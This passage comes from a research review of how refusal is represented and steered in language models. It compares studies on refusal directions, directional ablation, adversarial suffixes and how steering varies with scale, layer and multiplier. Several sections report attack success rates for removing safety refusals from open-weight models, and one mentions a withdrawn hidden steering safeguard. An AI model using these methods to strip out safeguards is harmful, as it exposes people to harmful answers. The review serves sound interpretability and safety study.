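This appears to contradict Arditi and colleagues, who removed refusal from smaller and older Gemma models with one direction. However, they searched all layers and positions for the vector that worked best, whereas Joad and colleagues used the same layer and position for every category in a given model. A low figure therefore means that the tested vector doesn't remove refusal, but a better one may exist for the same category.

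Another experiment by Joad and colleagues suggests that ablating a single safety-derived direction removes most safety refusals but leaves many refusals of other kinds. They ablated one such direction in Gemma and tested the model on requests it had previously refused. The refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% in the harm-related categories, as the earlier work would predict, but only to between 34% and 45% for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

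### How one direction can control a larger mechanism

A toy model shows why adding a direction can cause refusal even when ablating it doesn't remove refusal. Suppose a model reads two numbers from its residual stream and refuses if their sum is greater than 1. Harmless requests are at (0,0) and harmful ones at (2,2). The table shows the effect of adding a vector of length 2 to a harmless request, and of ablating the same direction from a harmful one.

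| Direction | Harmless request, vector added | Harmful request, direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | (2,0), sum 2, refuses | (0,2), sum 2, refuses |
| Second axis | (0,2), sum 2, refuses | (2,0), sum 2, refuses |
| Diagonal | (1.4,1.4), sum 2.8, refuses | (0,0), sum 0, answers |

Adding any of the three directions can cause refusal, since each raises the sum. Only ablating the diagonal removes refusal, because ablating one axis leaves the signal on the other. The professional-advice direction on Gemma behaves like one of the axes.

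The diagonal is also the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. It can fully add or remove refusal, even though refusal in this model depends on two separate signals, which might come from different layers and represent different things. A single vector captures their combined effect because harmful requests raise both signals together.

If the threshold is 3 instead of 1, ablating either axis leaves a sum of 2, so the model answers. The model then has two perpendicular directions that each remove refusal when ablated, but it still makes only one decision. Finding several such directions in a real model therefore doesn't show that the model has several ways of deciding to refuse.

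### Counting the dimensions

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions it takes to control refusal. They extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions and used each set to add refusal and to ablate it. They counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and the model behaved as intended.

Under their definition, a behaviour has dimension t if control improves, or at least does not get worse, as the number of directions rises to t, and if further directions bring little or no improvement. Both conditions must hold for adding and for ablating. As an invented example, suppose that sets of one, two, three and five directions succeed on 40%, 65%, 90% and 91% of requests. Success barely improves after three directions, so the behaviour is three-dimensional. If the first direction succeeds on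 95% and the others add nothing, the behaviour is one-dimensional.

By this test, safety refusals were one-dimensional in both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. A single direction computed from harmful and harmless requests achieved nearly all the control available. More than one direction worked, since three extraction methods each found an effective one on Qwen, and two of the three did on Llama.

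The test measures control, not the number of signals underlying it. In the toy model, the diagonal direction alone works on every request, so adding a second direction doesn't improve control, and the test counts refusal as one-dimensional even though it depends on two signals.

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals caused by an instruction to decline everything, including harmless questions. They computed directions for these refusals from pairs of written answers to the same harmless question, one refusing and the other helpful. Ablating five directions was not enough, as it had little effect on Llama and damaged the text on Qwen. The safety direction also did little to stop these refusals. The researchers conclude that refusal in general has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

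The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the safety result. On Llama, the five directions also failed to stop refusals of harmful requests that came without any instruction. One direction from the other comparison is enough to stop those refusals, so the failure there must come from the choice of directions. Wang and colleagues read these activations at the end of a finished answer, long after the model had begun to refuse or help. CAA also compares answers instead of requests, and it also had little effect on written refusals. A different set of five directions, or even a single one, might control instructed refusals. The experiment does establish that the direction for safety refusals doesn't control every kind of refusal.

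### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues make the most direct case against a single refusal direction. They trained vectors to have the two effects that Arditi and colleagues had looked for, rather than computing the vectors from averages. They then trained sets of perpendicular vectors, requiring that any mixture of them with no negative weights also control refusal. The possible mixtures of two vectors fill the wedge between them, and those of three or more fill a cone.

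The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest sampled directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. In the smallest Gemma model, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result. They count a behaviour as one-dimensional if one direction is enough, so a one-dimensional behaviour may have many different directions that are each enough, as each axis is in the toy model with the higher threshold. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own safety directions.

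Wollschläger and colleagues go further and claim that refusal involves several independent mechanisms. They found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other's presence in later layers, so perpendicular directions need not be independent. They therefore searched for directions that pass a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They found several such directions in each model. Each new direction removed less refusal than the one before, but clearly more than a random vector. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and ablating four or more raised it above the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction.

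These experiments are good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal. They are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because signals that feed into one decision would produce the same results. In the toy model, for example, ablating one axis leaves the value on the other unchanged, and ablating both lowers the sum more than ablating one. The search may also have favoured directions with similar effects, because the researchers trained every vector towards the same target replies. They generated those replies by steering with the difference in means, and they list the shared targets as a limitation.

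Text alone can move the model along one of the independent directions. The researchers searched for suffixes that would suppress that direction, and the ones they found led to harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. This result addresses another possible objection, that training could find directions the model never uses in normal use.

### Harmfulness and refusal

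A refusal may involve separate signals for judging a request harmful and for declining it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) reports a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction leads models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to make them refuse without reversing their assessment of harm.

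*HARC* (2026), a later paper on safety training, computes both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It takes the harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction from activations at a later token, just before the reply. Arditi and colleagues considered only positions after the request, so on this account their vector is closer to the refusal direction than to the harmfulness direction.

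Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal would also resolve an apparent disagreement about adversarial suffixes. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, and they contrast this with an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that suffixes barely changed the representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be correct if a suffix stops the model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful.

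Conversely, a LessWrong post on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally represents as harmless, which could explain some over-refusal.

The behavioural evidence for the separation comes partly from a task in which the model has to answer "No" or "Certainly". One of the researchers said in the discussion below the post that, without this restriction, a model steered along the refusal direction sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something like "No". This makes the refusal direction harder to interpret, since a "No" could be an answer to the question or the start of a refusal.

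Gemma's refusal to discuss yoga seems to fit less well, because the added vector led it to describe yoga as dangerous. But a model that has started to refuse usually gives a reason, most often danger. It also seems unwise to read much into stated reasons, because in Joad and colleagues' results they changed with the direction used while the refusal rate stayed about the same.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

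Models also decline questions they can't answer, and two studies from 2026 disagree about how much these refusals have in common with safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question asks about something fictional or unverifiable, another asks about something real but sensitive, and the other two are versions that a model should answer. They kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

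The directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a shared direction halfway between them, but this figure follows from the cosine similarity and adds no evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71 on the same measure.

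A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last few layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" over words such as "sure", and the remaining differences separated language about missing information from language about law and privacy. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. This would explain why Joad and colleagues' directions changed the reasons for refusing more than the rate. Steering results varied more across models than the geometry did. Adding either direction increased refusals a lot in one version of Llama but only a little in a version of Gemma.

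Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap. They compared the directions for three reasons to withhold an answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarities between these directions were 0.09 to 0.19, compared with Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79. Random directions in the model's activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the overlap is still greater than expected by chance.

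The difference probably comes from how the two teams built their comparisons. Son and colleagues used the same topics and phrasing for both kinds of refusal and reported the layer with the highest similarity. Itai and colleagues compared factual questions with harmful instructions and took each direction from the layer where steering worked best. Their model also didn't always abstain on questions about fictional things. When it answered one, its activations may have reflected an unfamiliar name but no tendency to refuse, which would make the resulting direction less similar to the one for safety refusals. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for other prompts.

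Itai and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed only in the phrase that should trigger abstention, such as a real or an invented book title. Directions computed from these pairs changed abstention more than directions computed from unrelated datasets, the method Arditi and colleagues had used. The comparison somewhat favours the matched pairs, because the test questions were built the same way.

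Even the small overlap had visible effects. Subtracting the harm direction changed how often the model abstained on the other two kinds of question, whereas subtracting the ambiguity direction hardly affected its refusal of harmful requests. In one example, when asked who played a made-up character in a real film, the unsteered model responded that it didn't recall any such character. With the harm direction subtracted, it named an actress who doesn't exist. If this happens often, it could contribute to the lower TruthfulQA scores of models with the refusal direction removed, but none of these studies tested that link.

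## Comparisons across model sizes

Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the models that companies sell access to are probably much larger. If steering vectors lose their effect as models grow, results from small models overstate both the usefulness of steering and the risk from it. Three studies compared several sizes within a model family. One found a weaker effect in larger models, one found a stronger effect, and one found no consistent change across families.

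### Adding a refusal vector to Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the weaker effect in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, where they applied CAA to Llama 2 Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used the multiple-choice refusal questions from the original CAA work and computed a vector at every layer. They then added or subtracted each vector at its own layer, one layer at a time and at every token position, and measured how much the model's preference for the refusing answer changed. The largest change at any layer was that model's peak effect.

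The peak effect shrank as the models grew. It occurred at about 0.4 of the model's depth, which would be around layer 13 of 32 in the smallest model and layer 32 of 80 in the largest. Subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it at all three sizes.

Ali and colleagues summarise the decline with a fitted curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect:

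y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

| Parameters | Exponential term | Peak effect y |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.127 | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 70 billion | under 0.001 | 0.08 |

Nearly all of the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The formula has three constants and the data cover only three model sizes, so it can exactly fit almost any three declining values, and there is no fourth size to test it on. It also fails outside the range of the data: below about 2.3 billion parameters, it predicts a peak effect above 1, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1.

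The original CAA results also show a weaker steering effect in the larger model, but they suggest a more gradual decline. In Panickssery and colleagues' figures, the difference in refusal probability between adding and subtracting the vector was 0.47 in the 7B model and 0.30 in the 13B model. This is a drop of about a third, compared with more than half on the fitted curve.

Ali and colleagues conjecture that the effect declines because larger models "drown out" the vector with more computation after it. The number of layers doesn't fit this explanation well. When the vector is added at 0.4 of the depth, about 19 layers follow it in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. The effect more than halved from the 7B to the 13B model, which has five more layers after the vector, but hardly changed from the 13B to the 70B model, which has another 24. Larger models also do more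 computation within each layer, so the conjecture could still be right, but the study doesn't test it.

They also conjecture that subtracting the vector works better than adding it because training on human feedback has already pushed chat models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to move down than up. Part of this asymmetry may come from the ceiling on probabilities already seen in the original CAA results, a ceiling that log-odds don't have. In Panickssery and colleagues' 7B results, subtracting the vector changed the probability of refusal 2.1 times as much as adding it did, but changed the log-odds only 1.3 times as much. For the 13B model, the ratio was 2.8 for probability and 1.9 for log-odds. The log-odds figures are rough because they are calculated from average probabilities instead of by averaging the log-odds of each question, but they suggest that the ceiling explains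 only part of the asymmetry.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar asymmetry in written answers. The study applied CAA to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used a language model to rate refusal in their answers to 24 refusal prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average score was 2.62 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 2.25, but adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. The unsteered score was well below the maximum, so a lack of room on the scale doesn't explain why adding the vector failed to increase refusal. This is further evidence that CAA refusal vectors are poor at adding refusal to free text, whatever the size of the model.

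The main limitation of the Llama 2 comparison is that Ali and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the vector. They list stronger vectors, and vectors at several layers at once, as future experiments. Their result therefore shows only that the vector has less effect on the larger models at the one strength they tested. A stronger vector might restore the effect, but it might also damage the text.

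### Removing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues came closer to measuring practical harm by counting harmful answers. They removed the refusal direction from six Llama 2 and Qwen models, gave them 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, and used a classifier to judge the answers. They ran the test with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Attack success rate (%) | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
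|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The apparent resistance of larger Llama 2 models to the intervention depends on the system prompt. With the prompt, success falls by a factor of five from 7B to 70B, but without it, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests. In both conditions, the 13B and 70B models differ by only three or four requests, which is well within chance. The only clear drop is between 7B and 13B, at 16 to 19 points. Ali and colleagues also found most of their decline between those two sizes, so the 7B model may simply be unusually easy to steer.

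The Qwen models show no clear decline in either column. The larger Llama 2 models also do not seem harder to attack in general. Arditi and colleagues list success rates of 34.5% at 7B, 28.0% at 13B and 36.0% at 70B for adversarial suffixes optimised separately for each request, again with the default system prompt.

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues first suspected that this difference explained the system prompt's effect on attack success, so they gave the Llama 2 prompt to two Qwen models. Attack success fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% at 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% at 14B. They then tried 12 system prompt settings on the 7B model from each family. Success averaged 30.0% on Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on Qwen, with a standard deviation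 of 5.9. Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts more closely, and a system prompt can evidently still make it refuse requests after its refusal direction is removed.

The right-hand column is the relevant one for open models because, as Arditi and colleagues point out, someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the system prompt. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the prompt in place. Without a system prompt, a tenfold increase in size gave Llama 2 limited protection and gave Qwen none.

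In all five model families that Arditi and colleagues tested, ablating the refusal direction reduced TruthfulQA accuracy less in the larger models. Across the four Qwen models, the loss shrank with each increase in size, from 4.6 points in the smallest to 1.4 in the largest. In Llama 2 it fell from 3.7 to 1.0. Attack success on Qwen didn't fall with size, so removing refusal from the larger Qwen models weakened their safety about as much as it did in the smaller ones, but affected their other answers less.

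### Unrelated vectors in Qwen models

The evidence for a stronger effect in larger models comes from vectors for traits that seem unrelated to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed CAA vectors for nine such traits, including sycophancy and openness, and measured how each vector changed the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. They tested six models, including Qwen 2.5 at four sizes.

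For each vector, they calculated how many percentage points the attack success rate changed per unit of the multiplier. Then they plotted this against the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that vectors pointing towards refusal make the model safer and those pointing away make it less safe. A steeper slope means that the same cosine similarity goes with a larger change in safety.

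Li and colleagues emphasise the slopes relating a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction to its effect on attack success. These are −125 at 7B, −181 at 14B and −193 at 32B, with no relation at 3B. If two vectors differed by 0.1 in cosine similarity, their effects on attack success would differ by about 12.5 points per unit of the multiplier in the 7B model and by about 19 in the 32B model. They conclude that larger models are significantly more sensitive to a vector's alignment with refusal.

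Those slopes come from requests with one attack template, an instruction to begin the reply with a set sentence. The appendix has the same analysis for plain requests and for a template with an instruction not to use the usual refusal language.

| Slope against cosine similarity | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | −22 | −27 | −20 | −29 |
| Set-opening template | 1 | −125 | −181 | −193 |
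| No-refusal-language template | −32 | −66 | −154 | −242 |

The slope grows with model size under both attack templates but shows no clear trend for plain harmful requests. This growth therefore reflects how steering combines with an attack. The 3B model lacks the relation only under the set-opening template, and behaves like the other models under the other two conditions.

Even under attack, a steeper slope does not always mean a larger change in safety. With the set-opening template, the average change in attack success across all vectors and multipliers was 13.5 points at 7B, 20.6 at 14B and 12.7 at 32B. The 32B model has the steepest slope but the smallest average change. One possible reason is that its trait vectors are closer to perpendicular to the refusal direction, so they have less alignment with it, even though each unit of alignment has more effect.

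Differences between model families are at least as large as those between sizes. Under the same template, the slope was −37 for Llama 2 7B, −82 for Gemma 7B and −125 for the Qwen model of about the same size.

### Why the trends differ

The three studies don't contradict each other, because they changed different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Intervention | Prompt | Outcome |
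|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Add or subtract a refusal vector of fixed strength at one layer | Multiple-choice question | Preference for the refusing answer |
| Arditi and colleagues | Ablate the refusal direction at every layer | Harmful request, with or without a system prompt | Share of harmful answers |
| Li and colleagues | Add or subtract vectors for other traits at one layer | Harmful request, with or without an attack template | Change in attack success relative to alignment with refusal |

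Vector length is a likely source of disagreement whenever a study adds a vector. Raj notes that the typical length of the residual stream varies with depth and architecture, so the same multiplier isn't the same dose in two models. He measures the dose as a ratio:

η = (length of the scaled vector) / (average length of the residual stream at that layer)

If the scaled vector has length 10 and the stream has length 50, η is 0.2. In a model whose stream has length 100, the same vector gives half the dose, an η of 0.1. The difference between the two kinds of answer may also be longer in the second model, so η has to be measured rather than guessed from the model's size. Ali and colleagues don't report it, so their larger models may resist steering or may have received a smaller dose. Raj's results can't distinguish these explanations because his four models are all about the same size, but repeating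 the Llama 2 comparison at a fixed η would distinguish them.

Vector length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between the distance separating a vector's two classes and how well the vector steers, and concluded that direction matters far more than length. But that result compares different behaviours, so it doesn't show what happens when a given vector is applied at half strength.

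Directional ablation largely avoids the problem because it has no multiplier to set. The ablation results without a system prompt are therefore the best available evidence on whether this kind of control fails in larger models, and they show little sign that it does up to 72 billion parameters.

The measured effect of a vector also depends on how likely the model was to give a harmful answer before steering. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 1. If the log-odds start at −4, the chance of a harmful answer rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. If an attack template has already raised them to −0.5, the same vector raises the chance from 38% to 62%. The increase in percentage points is about eight times as large, although the change in log-odds is the same. This could account for the gap between plain requests and attack templates in Li and colleagues' results. Comparing percentage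 points across model sizes can therefore mislead when the unsteered models differ in how firmly they refuse.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend to Llama 2 in the Pythia models. The average effect of steering on the probability of a target word grew about 3.4-fold from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, levelling off above 2.8 billion. The targets were simple concepts rather than refusal, but it would still be unwise to extrapolate from the Llama 2 trend that the smallest models are the easiest to steer.

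### Models above 100 billion parameters

No published measurements of refusal steering appear to exist for models with more than 100 billion parameters. The largest model in the studies above is the 72B version of Qwen, which Arditi and colleagues tested in 2024. Recent work has mostly used small models. Wang and colleagues' October 2026 experiments used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Raj's experiments a month later used models with at most 8 billion.

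These models differ from the largest ones in design as well as size. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) subtracted a refusal vector in three such models, all with fewer than 50 billion parameters. Attack success ranged from 65% to 95% across the models and three system-prompt settings, one of which included safety guidelines. However, *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that standard steering methods worked poorly on Mixtral, one of those three models, and attributes this to disturbed routing. Refusal steering can therefore work on mixture-of-experts models, but its success seems to depend on the details of the method.

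Developers have steered much more capable models, though for other purposes. Anthropic's system card (its published testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments on evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. According to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing the directions associated with this awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, though the effect was not enormous. A model that cooperates more with misuse presumably refuses less, but the vectors represented evaluation awareness, so the size of the effect is only weak evidence of what a refusal vector would do.

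Anthropic also planned to use steering in a released product. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 that lists steering vectors among the methods for limiting, without telling the user, the model's help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguard within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in the newsletter thezvi. The plan suggests Anthropic considered steering practical in a model of that scale. But the safeguard was meant to make answers less useful without an open refusal, so the plan isn't evidence that a vector can reliably control refusals in such a model.

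## Experiments that vary the layer, the multiplier and the token position

A weak steering result may mean that the model is hard to steer with that vector, or only that the researcher added the vector at the wrong layer, strength or token positions. Experiments that vary these settings within one model help distinguish these explanations. They also show how much of a vector's apparent reliability comes from searching for good settings.

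### Middle layers

Tan and colleagues tried every layer on validation questions before running their multiple-choice experiments. Joad and colleagues also used validation data to choose the layers for adding refusal to written answers. The first four rows below come from Tan and colleagues and the last three from Joad and colleagues.

| Model | Chosen layer | Layers in the model | Fraction of depth |
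|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 21 | 40 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30 | 80 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 26 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 42 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 32 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 7B | 14 | 32 | 0.44 |

All seven fall between 0.38 and 0.54 of the depth, close to the peak at 0.4 that Ali and colleagues found for refusal in Llama 2. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha chose refusal vectors at 0.43 to 0.58 in three more models, though they had ruled out the last fifth of the layers in advance.

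Tan and colleagues loosely explain the pattern by suggesting that each layer represents the text at a different level of abstraction, so steering should work best where that level matches the target concept. A model can't represent a request as harmful until it has combined the meanings of several words, which takes some layers. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a more flexible intervention on refusal, trained separately at each layer of two models. The intervention had little effect in early layers, was strongest in the middle and weakened towards the end.

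The exact layer may matter less than these choices suggest. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) added a "calm" vector to a model working on hacking challenges and predicted a single peak near layer 21. Instead, the average gain was positive at all five layers tested from 12 to 24, at 0.6, 2.3, 0.5, 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The uncertainty intervals all included zero, so the data can't identify a best layer within that range.

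### Where refusal is readable and where it can be changed

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. It is tempting to steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate, but a vector also needs later layers to act on it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares the two in models that handle text, images and sound. Steering usually peaked some layers before probe accuracy levelled off. The proposed explanation is that steering depends on the product of two factors: how much of the relevant information the model has already encoded, and how much processing remains. Some invented numbers show how this separates the two peaks:

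| Fraction of depth | Information encoded | Processing left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

A probe would work best at 0.8 of the model's depth and a steering vector at 0.5. The product of the information present at a layer and the layers remaining after it predicted the best steering layer exactly in a Qwen model and to within one layer in Phi-4. It failed in MiniCPM, where steering worked best at a late layer even though the information was present in early layers, with many layers remaining.

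Steering at a layer where probes read a concept well may have no effect on the model's behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered happiness at a layer where probes were close to their best, and the behaviour didn't change. The probes detected the shift at that layer, but it faded within a few layers, which the paper attributes to the model repairing itself. When happiness was steered at a range of layers instead, the shift lasted to the output.

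The evidence specific to refusal is less clear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* includes a test on Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, in which readability and steering effect rose together with depth (a correlation of 0.945). The recommended layer was about four fifths of the way through. The researchers measured the effect as a change in token probabilities, which a vector close to the output can shift directly. They also generated full replies, but only at the first layer, where steering did nothing, and at the recommended one, where the model stopped refusing. A middle layer might have worked as well. It is plausible but not established that readability and steering effect peak at different layers for refusal.

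### What happens as the multiplier rises

Joad and colleagues measured refusal at several multipliers. These are their results for adding the hate-speech direction to Llama 3 8B:

| Multiplier | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 53 | 32 |
| 1 | 56 | 33 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 100 |

At multipliers up to 0.5, the vector does very little. At 0.75 and 1, it adds more refusals of harmful requests than of harmless ones, so there is a narrow useful range. By 2.5, the model refuses everything. Most of the change happens between 1 and 2.5, where the paper gives no measurements.

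On Gemma 2 9B, the useful range looks wider. The same category's direction gave 94% refusal and 22% over-refusal at a multiplier of 10, 98% and 65% at 30, and 100% for both at 60. With the direction for incomplete requests, over-refusal rose more slowly, from 20% at a multiplier of 10 to 38% at 30, 47% at 60 and 88% at 100. The paper's main table gives 94% instead of 88% for that last setting, so small differences between such figures mean little.

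Those curves level off because they count only refusals. When the score also depends on the quality of the text, the curve comes back down. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, not including refusal, at multipliers from 1 to 20. A judge model's rating of the target trait rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate multiplier and then fell. Ratings of coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest multipliers, so the quality of the text had already dropped when the trait rating peaked. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 when the researchers told the model to adopt the trait instead of steering it.

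The effect of increasing the multiplier depended on the behaviour. A minority of behaviours, mostly those involving formatting, benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples also worked at larger multipliers than vectors computed from fewer, perhaps because averaging over more examples leaves less noise to amplify.

Harmful output follows a similar curve. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.5-27B with 313 harmful requests and five steering strengths. The share of replies that were both harmful and coherent was low under weak steering and low again under strong steering, which made the text incoherent. A low score can mean that the model kept its safeguards or that it could no longer write coherently, and evaluators who test safety at a single multiplier could easily mistake one for the other.

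The effect of the multiplier also depends on the layer. For the calm vector in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, doubling the usual multiplier at layer 15 pushed performance below that of the unsteered model, and reversing the vector's sign was especially harmful to performance. At layer 21, the range of useful multipliers was narrower, but reversing the vector reduced performance less. A researcher who picks the best layer at one multiplier, then the best multiplier at that layer, can miss the best combination.

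### Relative strength

Joad and colleagues scaled all their directions to length one, then used multipliers of 100 on Gemma, 2.5 on Llama and 15 on Qwen for their main results. A multiplier of 10 was already enough for Gemma, and most of the remaining gap between Gemma and Llama probably comes from differences in the length of the models' activations. The multipliers therefore don't show that Gemma is 40 times harder to steer than Llama.

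Raj's ratio η, here called relative strength, corrects for this by dividing the scaled vector's length by the activation's length. In an invented example, suppose activations have length 400 in model A and 10 in model B, and the steering vector has length 1 in both. Multipliers of 100 in A and 2.5 in B then both give η = 0.25. Swapping the multipliers would give about 0.006 in A, which is probably too small to have a noticeable effect, and 10 in B, which would almost certainly make the text incoherent.

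The ratio η matters because these models divide the activation by its overall size before each attention or feed-forward block. Cheng and colleagues show that, for a steered activation, this step divides both the original activation and the added vector by the size of their sum. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, and we ignore the learned weights that rescale individual numbers, the block receives the original content multiplied by 1/√(1+η²) and the vector at a size of η/√(1+η²), on a scale where the unsteered activation would have size 1.

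| Relative strength η | Original content | Added vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This simplified calculation reproduces much of the measured pattern. At first, raising the multiplier increases the vector's share while barely shrinking the original content. Past a ratio of about 3, raising it further adds almost nothing to the vector's share but keeps shrinking the information about the request. This would explain why steered replies drift off topic.

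Some researchers already express steering strength in units of the typical activation size at the layer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI tried values from 0.05 to 0.75 in these units and kept the highest one that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. Others use the difference in means at its original length. Tan and colleagues argue that this length suits the model's activations, so that a multiplier of 1 means the same thing across layers and concepts. In Braun's measurements, however, traits whose contrastive pairs differed in direction had relatively short vectors, so a multiplier of 1 steered the model less strongly toward them.

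Matching relative strength doesn't make doses fully comparable across layers either. Khan and colleagues scaled their vectors in proportion to the activation length at each layer. In a model with 2 billion parameters, that length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same setting added a vector 2.5 times as long at layer 24. They attribute the collapse of the text at that layer to the longer vector. But if the activations were also 2.5 times as long, the relative strength was the same at both layers, and something else must have made the model more fragile near its output.

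### Which tokens the vector comes from

To build a steering vector, a researcher has to choose which tokens to record activations at. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 20 targets such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the target and was readable. The table gives average success rates.

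| Text the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Steering vectors worked best when taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model would start to answer. They worked worst when averaged over a finished answer, even though that text shows the behaviour most plainly. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text it has already produced is a poor source for this.

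They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, that are finished once the answer appears. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that included it. They also explain that averaging over a prompt and its answer works fairly well because a model in the middle of an angry reply, for example, is still preparing to write more angry text. When they removed the direction associated with being about to act from the averaged vectors, success fell from 0.52 to 0.31 on Gemma, from 0.53 to 0.33 on Qwen and from 0.23 to 0.15 on Llama.

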